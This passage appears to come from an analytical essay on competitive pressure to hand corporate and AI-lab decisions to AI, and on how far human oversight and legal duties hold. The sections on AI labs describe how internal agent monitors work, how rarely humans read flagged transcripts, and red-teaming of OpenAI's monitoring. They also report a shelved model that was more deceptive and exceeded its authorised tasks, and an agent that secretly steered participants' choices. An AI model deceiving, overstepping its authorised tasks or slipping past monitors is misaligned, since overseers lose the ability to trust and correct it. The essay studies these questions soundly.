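The people who run a small accounting firm usually own it, so nobody can buy it against their will. Orekoff estimates that the owners of roughly half of the 87,000 firms will retire within five to seven years, so a buyer can wait for them. Most owners who sell to Numica stay on part-time for up to four years to look after their oldest clients. Current goes further and lets its partner firms keep some of their equity, their leadership and their local brand.

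This resembles Alchian's account of market selection more than Manne's account of takeovers. An owner who has checked every return by hand for thirty years can retire without ever changing her mind or losing a vote, and the next owner then works differently.

The largest purchase involved a listed company with a board. In May 2026 Long Lake agreed to buy American Express Global Business Travel, which arranges business trips for companies, for about $6.3 billion. Travel Weekly's *Long Lake Management to acquire American Express GBT for $6.3 billion* puts the price at 60.2% above the last closing price. Four shareholders held 69% of the stock, so a hostile bidder could not have bought a majority without at least one of them. Long Lake did not need a hostile bid, because a committee of independent directors led the negotiations and unanimously recommended the sale, according to Covington (2026),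 a law firm that worked on the deal. Shareholders later approved it, according to *Global Business Travel Group Stockholders Approve Long Lake Merger Agreement* (Bannon, 2026).

Long Lake buys service companies to modernise them with AI, but the travel company had other reasons to sell. Business Travel News reported rumours that it had been exploring a sale since the previous November, after failing to lift its share price. The company also does not seem to have been resisting AI. In July it launched a connection that lets Anthropic's assistant, Claude, book business travel, according to PYMNTS's *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel* (2026). It had already agreed to the sale by then, so Long Lake's plans may have influenced the launch.

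General Catalyst has also taken part in a contested takeover, but with the support of the target's board. It and Trian, Nelson Peltz's investment firm, agreed to buy the asset manager Janus Henderson. Another asset manager, Victory Capital, then made a higher, unsolicited offer. Basil reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the board had rejected Victory's offer as uncertain in value and hard to complete, partly because clients might withhold the consent Victory needed. Trian and General Catalyst later raised their offer by $3 a share, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton.

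If the shippers who use a company like Northgate valued human approval and had contracts that let them leave after a change of owner, a bidder who planned to abolish the approvals might lose most of their business.

### Activists who demand more AI

Shareholders can also press a company's board without buying the company. PhocusWire reported that Starboard Value, an activist fund with more than 9% of the travel website Tripadvisor, wrote to the directors in February 2026 to complain about their "lack of urgency", including on AI. Starboard also threatened to try to replace much of the board. In March the company agreed to add four directors (Roughneen, 2026, *AI lights up new avenues for activists while reviving classic themes*). Tripadvisor's board was already weak, because its chair had faced 70% opposition at the 2025 annual meeting. Starboard wanted a better AI product for people planning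 holidays, which a company could build without delegating any of its own decisions to AI.

Irenic Capital came closer to asking for delegation. In March 2026 it told Snap, the company behind Snapchat, that AI "can and should replace many existing roles". Dixon, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*, note that Snap announced a month later that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI. The timing suggests that Irenic had some influence, but it could not threaten to vote against the board, because Snap's publicly traded shares carry no votes and its two founders control the company. The founders may have wanted the cuts anyway. The cuts did not end the pressure from investors, and by early May a second fund, Randian Capital, was calling for Snap to put itself up for sale.

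Other boards faced milder demands. The dating company Match Group avoided a proxy fight in 2025 by giving a board seat to a former television executive whom Anson Funds supported. Anson said the agreement would help Match lead an AI-driven "revolution" in online dating, according to Diligent's *Activists zero in on tech with record board gains*. Fivespan Partners urged the New York Times to use AI for translations, cheaper video and paywalls that adapt to the reader. Axios' *Activist urges New York Times to further embrace AI* (2025) adds that the newspaper has usually fended off activists. Elliott Management thought investors were too worried about AI's effect on the London Stock Exchange Group, and asked the company to explain its strategy better.

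Some investor campaigns that mention AI have nothing to do with how a company makes decisions. Palliser Capital wants Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, to charge more for a material used in AI chips. Starboard wants Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner, to supply electricity to the AI industry. Any count of AI campaigns that includes these will exaggerate the pressure on boards to delegate decisions to AI.

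Miles, Rosewater and Williams (2026), in *Activist Investors Are Holding Boards Accountable for AI Strategy*, list activists' usual requests: higher margins from AI, a clearer strategy, more productive sales staff, and changes in how the company spends its capital. Some activists also want new directors who can oversee the changes. The list does not include letting AI make or approve management's decisions. Miles, Rosewater and Williams work at Morgan Stanley, and Dixon and colleagues work at the communications firm Edelman Smithfield. Both firms advise companies that fear activists, which gives the firms a reason to make the threat look serious, so they would probably have mentioned such a demand if they had come across one.

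Miles adds that activists have not yet broadly attacked companies for spending too much on AI, though he expects this to change if the returns don't appear. For now, a director who wants to slow down has few allies among activist funds.

### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let an AI assistant take over much of its customer service, then began recruiting human agents again in 2025. Its chief executive said the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. In the same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 planned job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot. It did so after its staff union challenged the cuts and reported that calls were increasing.

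Both companies brought back human customer service staff, but neither case involved an oversight body taking back a power it had given to AI. Automating customer service is also unusually easy to reverse, because customers complain about mistakes within weeks and a company can hire new staff quickly. If Northgate abolished its approval committee, the first ruinous contract might not come for years, and by then the people who knew how to spot one could have retired.

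Accounting may already be heading towards such a shortage. American colleges awarded 55,152 accounting degrees in the 2023–24 academic year, 6.6% fewer than the year before. Numica's head of operations told Orekoff that a regional firm where she once worked used to get about 150 interns a year from one university and now gets fewer than 60. AI may not have caused this decline.

### What companies disclose about human control

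Large companies rarely discuss publicly what they might lose by delegating decisions to AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. One of these, "loss of human agency", includes people handing key decisions to AI. Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it, all in the information sector. None of the other 100, drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000, did. The researchers estimate that 0.4% of the top 1,000 acknowledge this risk, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 3.1%.

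A company that is silent about this risk has not necessarily given decisions to AI. Saeri and colleagues recorded which risks companies named, but not their rules about who makes decisions. Northgate would count as silent if its annual report described its approval committee but didn't mention the danger of doing without one. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they seldom tied it to a particular risk. Most of the documents date from early 2026 or before, and the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

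Surveys of executives, investors and clients provide even less evidence on who has the final say. Ferreira's article for ECGI cites survey evidence that AI use among top executives grew by more than 50% in 2025, and that chief executives used it more often than their colleagues. The article doesn't describe the sample or name the sponsor, and executives who consult AI every day may still make every decision themselves. Edelman Smithfield asked more than 300 institutional investors how they judge a company's AI strategy, and they ranked its contribution to revenue as the most useful measure. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, surveyed over 1,800 professionals for a 2026 report. It found that 78% of corporate clients considered AI-enabled improvements in quality very important or essential, though these clients may still want a person to be responsible for the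 work.

In Governance Intelligence's *How activist investors could turn AI use into a governance test* (2026), Nithya Das predicts that investors will ask whether directors who don't use AI are meeting their legal duties. Das is an executive at Diligent, which sells software to boards.

### What a clear case would look like

Suppose Northgate uses the same software as Southline for everything except the final approval of contracts, which it leaves to a human committee. Its profits fall behind Southline's because customers won't wait for the committee. A bidder offers $8.50 a share and announces that it will abolish the committee. The directors refuse, saying they want to keep people in charge. The bidder wins the board election, completes the purchase and, within a year, lets AI sign contracts.

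Each detail would rule out another explanation. If Northgate's other software were out of date, the bidder might have wanted to replace only that software. If the directors were eager to sell, as at the travel company, nobody would have overruled them. If the new owner kept the committee, the approvals were probably not what had held the share price down. A proxy contest over the same rule would be almost as informative, even if nobody bought the company.

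The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that boards can safely keep human approvals. Few companies seem to have a written approval rule that a bidder could attack, and AI systems good enough to make such a rule expensive are very new. Directors who expect a bid may also drop the rule before the bid arrives. Private owners can abolish an approval step without announcing it, so the first companies bought for this reason may publish no accounts.

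## How far AI companies have handed decisions and review to AI

AI developers publish more about their delegation to AI than most companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released figures on how much of their research AI does. The two companies compete closely, use their strongest models in-house, and have written safety rules that people can enforce or drop. Their handling of those rules is the closest available evidence on whether people keep their authority as delegating gets easier every month.

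### What counts as handing over

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, bring many of these figures together. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. By "handoff" they mean the transfer of AI research and development to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They divide it into three parts:

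- **Doing the work**, such as writing code and preparing training data.
- **Reviewing the work**, which includes watching other agents for harmful behaviour.
- **Deciding**, which covers both the choice of experiments and the approval of serious steps, such as releasing a model.

Handoff is complete when no person has a role in any of these.

Pistillo and colleagues argue for regulation in which a US government centre would set a standard for what companies disclose about handoff, and independent assessors would check the disclosures. Apollo already does this kind of work, so it could benefit. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and their meaning depends on how each company defined them.

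### Who does the work

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. An earlier report, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, gave a lower figure. Neither figure shows who decided what to merge. If an AI system drafted every contract at Northgate and the committee rejected half of them, AI would still have written 100% of the contracts Northgate signed.

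Anthropic also rates its research tasks from no AI involvement to full autonomy, using a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, AI "leads" a task, which means it completes most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

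To produce the ratings, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated AI's share of the work.

The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much AI's contribution grew. Suppose AI did 70% of a typical task in February and 80% in August, and that it counts as leading a task once it does 75% of the work. The share of such tasks led by AI would jump from zero to 100%, although AI's contribution had grown by only a seventh.

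In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and release decisions to AI. The definition of an AI-led task doesn't support this, because people still approve the output. Later in the report, they say consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control.

### What the waiting time means

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, calls human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. The study found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026). That figure covers only interactive sessions, which employees start themselves, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the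 study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

If agents never had to wait, such a session would finish in a fifth of the time. Anthropic as a whole would not necessarily work five times as fast, because an employee with five agents can leave each of them idle for 80% of the day and still be busy all day. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent may also be waiting for an instruction or a missing fact rather than approval. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of the oversight penalty.

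The study is better evidence of overload, which in Aghion and Tirole's model moves real authority to subordinates. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and 19 hours in the research organisation. Even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produced. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

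So far this has not visibly lowered code quality. According to PyTorchKR's summary, agent-written code was deleted or reversed no more often than human-written code. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would miss flaws that nobody has noticed.

A laboratory that refused all AI help would probably improve its models much more slowly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how AI affects Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. By those estimates, a laboratory without AI would move at 1.2 times the old pace, 40% slower than Anthropic. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests,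 and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

That 40% is the loss from doing the work without AI, and the loss from keeping human approval of releases might be far smaller. Suppose a new model takes 25 weeks to develop and people then spend one week deciding whether to release it. Dropping the human decision would save about 4% of the total time. If AI later cut development to two and a half weeks, the same decision would take up 29% of the total. The same bottleneck calculation applied to freight contracts, and it suggests that the pressure to drop human release decisions is still at an early stage.

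### Fifty transcripts a week

AI already does nearly all the reviewing. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026, according to IT之家, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 actions. Another system reads transcripts of agents' work and flags roughly 100,000 a week for closer inspection. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50 with the highest priority.

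On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, people read one in every 2,000 agent transcripts that the monitors flag. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues infer that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people read at most one in a million. OpenAI's reports imply that it escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions for review.

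A person who picked 50 transcripts at random each week would do worse than AI, because the sample would contain no flagged transcripts at least nine weeks in ten. Letting AI choose what people read is sensible when there are 50 million transcripts, but people then depend on the AI system to recognise what they should see. Human review is nominal for almost all agent activity at Anthropic. Whether people keep real authority over the dangerous activity that remains depends on how well the monitors rank it and how well people judge the cases they receive.

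Nobody appears to have published a test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. American airports already test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens.

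Such a test would help distinguish real authority from formal authority, which an approval rate alone cannot do. If someone slipped ten ruinous contracts into Northgate's pile each year, stopping nine would clearly show that the committee had real authority, while stopping only one would suggest that its review was little more than a formality. Reviewers who suspect a test may try harder than usual, so the results would probably overstate how well they normally review.

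People can still intervene successfully, but it can take hours. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. If Northgate's committee took that long over a contract with a two-hour veto period, the contract would take effect before the committee could block it.

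A larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags, which would take people almost two years to read at 50 a week. The company would presumably assign more reviewers, but agents would keep working while it found them.

### Which decisions people have kept

Pistillo and colleagues find that AI companies have handed decision-making to AI less than other parts of their work. Chief executives, chief scientists, safety officers and safety committees still make the major go/no-go decisions, and people still set the general direction of research. Companies are handing over the choice of individual experiments sooner. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was setting the direction. Models did well on TasteVal, which gives laboratories good reason to let them choose experiments.

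According to Pistillo and colleagues, it remains unclear which decisions AI companies commit to leaving to people however capable AI becomes. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions", but it has not said which. Without a published list, a company could hand an important decision to AI without breaking any rule, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

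Human approval may also fail in the way Aghion and Tirole describe, and Pistillo and colleagues cite their paper on this point. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic trial in which each participant had an AI agent that secretly favoured one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often participants would have chosen it without the agent, so the figure alone doesn't measure the agent's influence.

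They expect handoff to be complete soon and say that AI companies expect this between 2027 and 2028, citing a newsletter by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and a post by OpenAI. But a company can have AI that is able to build its successor and still require a person to approve the result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", where recursive self-improvement means AI developing ever better versions of itself. This is a clear statement of intent, but it binds the company less than a written rule would.

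### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its best-known written rule, shows how much such a rule can bind a company. The policy, published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. A year later, Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

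On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic now writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its most capable models in some situations, but these depend on its competitors:

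| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as strong |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, though since October 2024 Anthropic could lower the safeguards it required | No commitment to delay |

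Competition puts the most pressure on a company in the last situation, and a single careless rival is enough to create it. If Anthropic had five close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only 33%. This promise would apply even less often than that, because Anthropic also requires strong evidence about each competitor. The latest version, from July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

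Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

This argument closely resembles Fried and Reiter's point that unguarded companies take whatever business a guarded one refuses. It is strongest when rivals are evenly matched and weakest when the company is ahead, and the new policy reflects this. But every company in a race can make the same argument. Three laboratories that would all prefer to pause together could each decide that pausing alone was pointless, so none would pause.

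Anthropic also gave up the promise before it had to, without any visible conflict between the rule and the market. Its new policy describes a careful developer pausing while others move ahead and says "this situation has not yet arisen". The company dropped the rule because it expected the rule to put it at a competitive disadvantage, much as directors might drop Northgate's approvals before any bidder appeared.

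Anthropic capitulated openly, on a known date, when it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, which he considers oversimplified but not wrong.

People kept the decision itself, however. Anthropic's managers can still pause, but in the hardest case they no longer have to. Whether that matters depends on how far one trusts their judgement under pressure. People promise to pause because they expect their judgement to weaken when a rival is about to overtake them, although a defender of the change could say that a promise the company would have broken anyway protected nobody.

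The new policy gives the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust an extra formal power. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's risk assessments and then inform both bodies. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose the danger anyway, the board and the trust must each explicitly approve it. Managers still write the assessment, so the trustees' authority in practice depends on how well they can check it.

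Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, a duty it introduced when it dropped the promise to pause. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin puts the gap at 11 months. A lapse like this can happen without pressure from rivals, and outsiders learned of it through the reporting duty.

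### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI added its own exception for competition in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI could lower its safeguard requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it had to confirm that the rival had released such a model, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

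These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly, since it would have to announce the change. They also require a rival to act first, whereas Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation. But OpenAI itself judges the risk, and remaining more protective than a rival is not a demanding standard when the rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards rated eight out of ten and the rival's rated two, OpenAI could drop to three and still meet it.

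The clause formally permits OpenAI to give way, so its existence doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept or lost its authority. People would still decide whether to use the clause. A similar clause at Northgate would let the directors shorten their reviews once Southline stopped reviewing contracts, as long as they still reviewed a little more than Southline did.

Staff at both companies have proposed limits that would also apply to their rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and not cross one until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks in the measure Pachocki suggested. Clark describes a statement, signed by leading figures at several competing laboratories, that asks the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.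 If the collective action problem is what stops companies from pausing, it is consistent for them to ask for a common rule, but asking requires little of them until somebody imposes one.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also enforced its standards even when that disrupted its release plans. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

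People at the company stopped a product after receiving bad news about it, even though rivals were releasing their own models. This is good evidence that people kept real authority over a major decision. A company that treated its safety tests as a formality would have released the model or adjusted the standard. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

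The sacrifice was limited, though. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for something better. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a company that cared only about profit might have held it back too. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that failed a test only the safety staff cared about.

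Jain, who stopped the release, is part of OpenAI's management. The company's Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to stop a release, but when managers shelve a model themselves, their decision doesn't test whether they would obey the committee. The case therefore supports the view that people at OpenAI still make release decisions, but it is weaker evidence about the committee that is supposed to overrule them.

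### Letting outsiders look

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators much more access than before. Earlier access had been limited. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of Anthropic's August report using only the company's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

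On 15 October Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the arrangement to having examiners work inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

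Competition limited outside scrutiny of Anthropic even though the company had invited it. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers must take much of the reasoning on trust. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through.

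Evaluators have already changed how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. Two researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported in October that it had been incomplete, and OpenAI has since extended it to every training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's staff gained some authority over their agents, because they can now find out about behaviour they would previously have missed.

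The evaluators can report on a decision but cannot approve, stop or reverse it, so they are not an oversight body. They are most useful to people who have those powers. Trustees who meet a few times a year will understand few of management's proposals unaided, and an evaluator inside the company could give them a source of information that managers do not control. However, both companies granted this access voluntarily, and Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

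## Laws that require human decision-makers

OpenAI and Anthropic can end their evaluators' access, just as Northgate's board can drop its human approvals. None of them can repeal a law, and a law also binds their rivals. If a statute required people to approve every large freight contract, Southline's contracts would take 28 hours too, and no shipper could get a faster answer by switching. Northgate's oversight penalty would disappear, although shippers would still have to wait.

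A law that requires human decision-makers relieves the pressure to delegate to AI only among rivals it covers. If a foreign carrier can sign the same contract in 8 hours, Northgate and Southline will both lose business to it and have a reason to lobby for repeal.

### How companies obtained laws against takeovers

American companies that feared a takeover often turned to their state legislatures for help. Between 1968 and 1981, 38 states passed laws that made hostile bids slow and risky, according to Karpoff and Wittry. Most of these laws made bidders disclose their plans 10 to 30 days before an offer, let the target company demand a hearing before a state official, and exposed bidders to damages. In June 1982 the US Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE* because it burdened commerce between states. The ruling effectively ended the other 37 laws too.

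Ohio passed a new kind of takeover law within five months, and 43 states eventually passed at least 153 such laws. Karpoff and Wittry list 49 laws that at least 46 named companies had promoted, usually because the companies faced an actual or rumoured bid. On 28 July 1987, Mesa Petroleum announced that it would buy $15 million of Boeing's shares. Within two weeks, Washington State's legislature met in special session and passed a law to protect Boeing. Executives of the bus company Greyhound wrote Arizona's law.

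Incumbents therefore entrenched themselves through legislation as well as their charters. The laws may have had little effect on company performance, as Baker found, but they show how quickly legislators can act for a large local employer.

Takeover laws left the choice with directors, who could usually suspend them by approving a bid, as Karpoff and Wittry note in their survey. Most also let companies opt out. A law requiring human approval, by contrast, would have to bind directors who wanted to delegate. Northgate would probably lobby for it and Southline against it, and legislators might struggle to tell whether Northgate wanted to protect shippers from bad contracts or itself from a faster rival.

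The courts upheld the newer takeover laws as part of each state's authority over companies incorporated there. A company can escape such a law by reincorporating in another state. Karpoff and Wittry cite evidence that few companies reincorporated because of takeover laws, but a costly human-approval rule could give companies a much stronger reason to move.

A rule that applies where people work is harder to avoid than one that depends on where a company is incorporated. Since April 2026, Delaware law has made clear that AI systems cannot hold licences as nurses or physicians, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A Delaware hospital cannot avoid the rule by incorporating in Nevada. But this kind of licensing rule does not limit how heavily a human doctor relies on AI.

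### Human directors and their duties in Delaware

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* has a corporation's board direct its business unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The law also requires directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings (cited in *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). So a Delaware corporation cannot do what Kazakhstan's wealth fund did and make an AI system a voting director. But the clause only governs who can be a director, so Northgate's board would still comply if its nine directors voted for whatever their system recommended.

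The code also lets a charter transfer the board's powers to some other "person or persons". That could become a loophole if the law recognised companies run by AI as legal persons.

Directors' duties limit delegation more than the rule about who may serve does. Delaware's courts let a board delegate operational work but not its basic responsibility for managing the company. Pricing freight contracts looks like operational work, so Northgate's board could probably delegate it lawfully. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, considers it uncontroversial that directors may use AI and adds that they may sometimes have to. But he finds that courts have given almost no specific guidance on how far directors may rely on it.

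In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known precedent on careless approval, Delaware's Supreme Court found that directors had breached their duty by approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without properly informing themselves. The following year, the state let companies exempt directors from paying damages for such carelessness. At a company with this exemption, a director who approved an AI system's merger proposal without reading it might breach her duty without owing damages.

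Directors also have a duty of oversight, which Delaware's courts developed from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Roughly, directors are liable if, in bad faith, they make no attempt to monitor the company or ignore clear warnings. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) applies this duty to companies that use AI to build better AI. Because monitoring is expensive, a company that goes without it has made a deliberate economic choice, which is easier to call bad faith than an accidental lapse. If courts accept this argument, cutting monitoring to keep up with rivals will count against directors. However, the duty requires a board to have a monitoring system but doesn't require people to run it, so AI monitors like Anthropic's might be enough.

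Liability law could encourage companies to delegate decisions to AI. According to Petrin, a company in Canada or the United Kingdom is usually liable for harm to outsiders only if some person did wrong. If nobody could have foreseen what an AI system would do, the company may not be liable, because no person did wrong. He thinks such cases are rare, because lawyers can usually trace the harm to poor design, testing or supervision.

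Petrin expects the law to eventually hold companies directly responsible, with managers' personal fault playing only a small part. That would help victims, but it would give directors less personal reason to read what they sign.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law deals more directly with how well people oversee AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Its aim is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, guard against trusting them too much, override their output and stop them.

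Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act also covers foreign developers that sell high-risk systems in the EU, so they cannot avoid it by moving their headquarters. Freight pricing is not on the high-risk list, so in Europe Article 14 would cover Northgate's recruitment software but not its freight contracts.

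These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, 2 August 2028. Lawmakers can postpone a rule much as a board can drop one, but they have to do so in public.

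Article 14 leaves open whether a person who approves every AI recommendation complies. It sets no minimum number of refusals, and such a minimum would make little sense, because approving everything is correct if the system has made no mistakes. Compliance depends mainly on what the overseer is able to do. A recruiter who approves all 1,000 recommendations she receives has a good case that she complied if she had time to examine them and could have rejected any of them. If she had only ten seconds for each, a regulator could argue that she was never able to oversee the system.

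EU privacy law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, and a 2023 ruling suggests that courts may look beyond who formally signs off on them. The EU's highest court held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA could itself count as such a decision if the lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender made the formal choice. A court could reason the same way about a recruiter who approved everything an AI system recommended, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act has different wording and a different purpose.

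### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". He argues that rules requiring this oversight make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supposedly checks it.

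Green proposes making institutions, instead of individual reviewers, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that the proposed human review works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Green's argument is strongest for tasks that AI already does better than the people reviewing it, and there are more of these tasks every year. In the experiments on human review, people tended to make the results of such tasks worse.

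Reviewers may also take the blame for mistakes they had no real chance of catching. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning by Ranisch and colleagues that doctors and patients can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame when an AI system they don't understand fails. If Northgate's committee had two minutes to approve a ruinous contract, the company could still blame the committee.

Kandikatla and Radeljić would keep human oversight but adjust it to the risk. A person would take part in individual decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, and would only monitor the system where the risk was low. This would focus people's attention where it matters most. They also want overseers to have regular training and enough authority to challenge the AI system, though neither would give reviewers more time. They accept that reviewers may have little room to override a system in practice.

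A more convincing reply, borrowed from Green's own proposal, is that a law could require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. For instance, it could make both Northgate and Southline take the kind of test with planted flaws that Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI companies. Neither company could then save money by using a committee that signed everything. But if no human committee could pass the test, legislators would have to choose between keeping AI out of the task and giving up on human review.

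### Whether feasibility is enough

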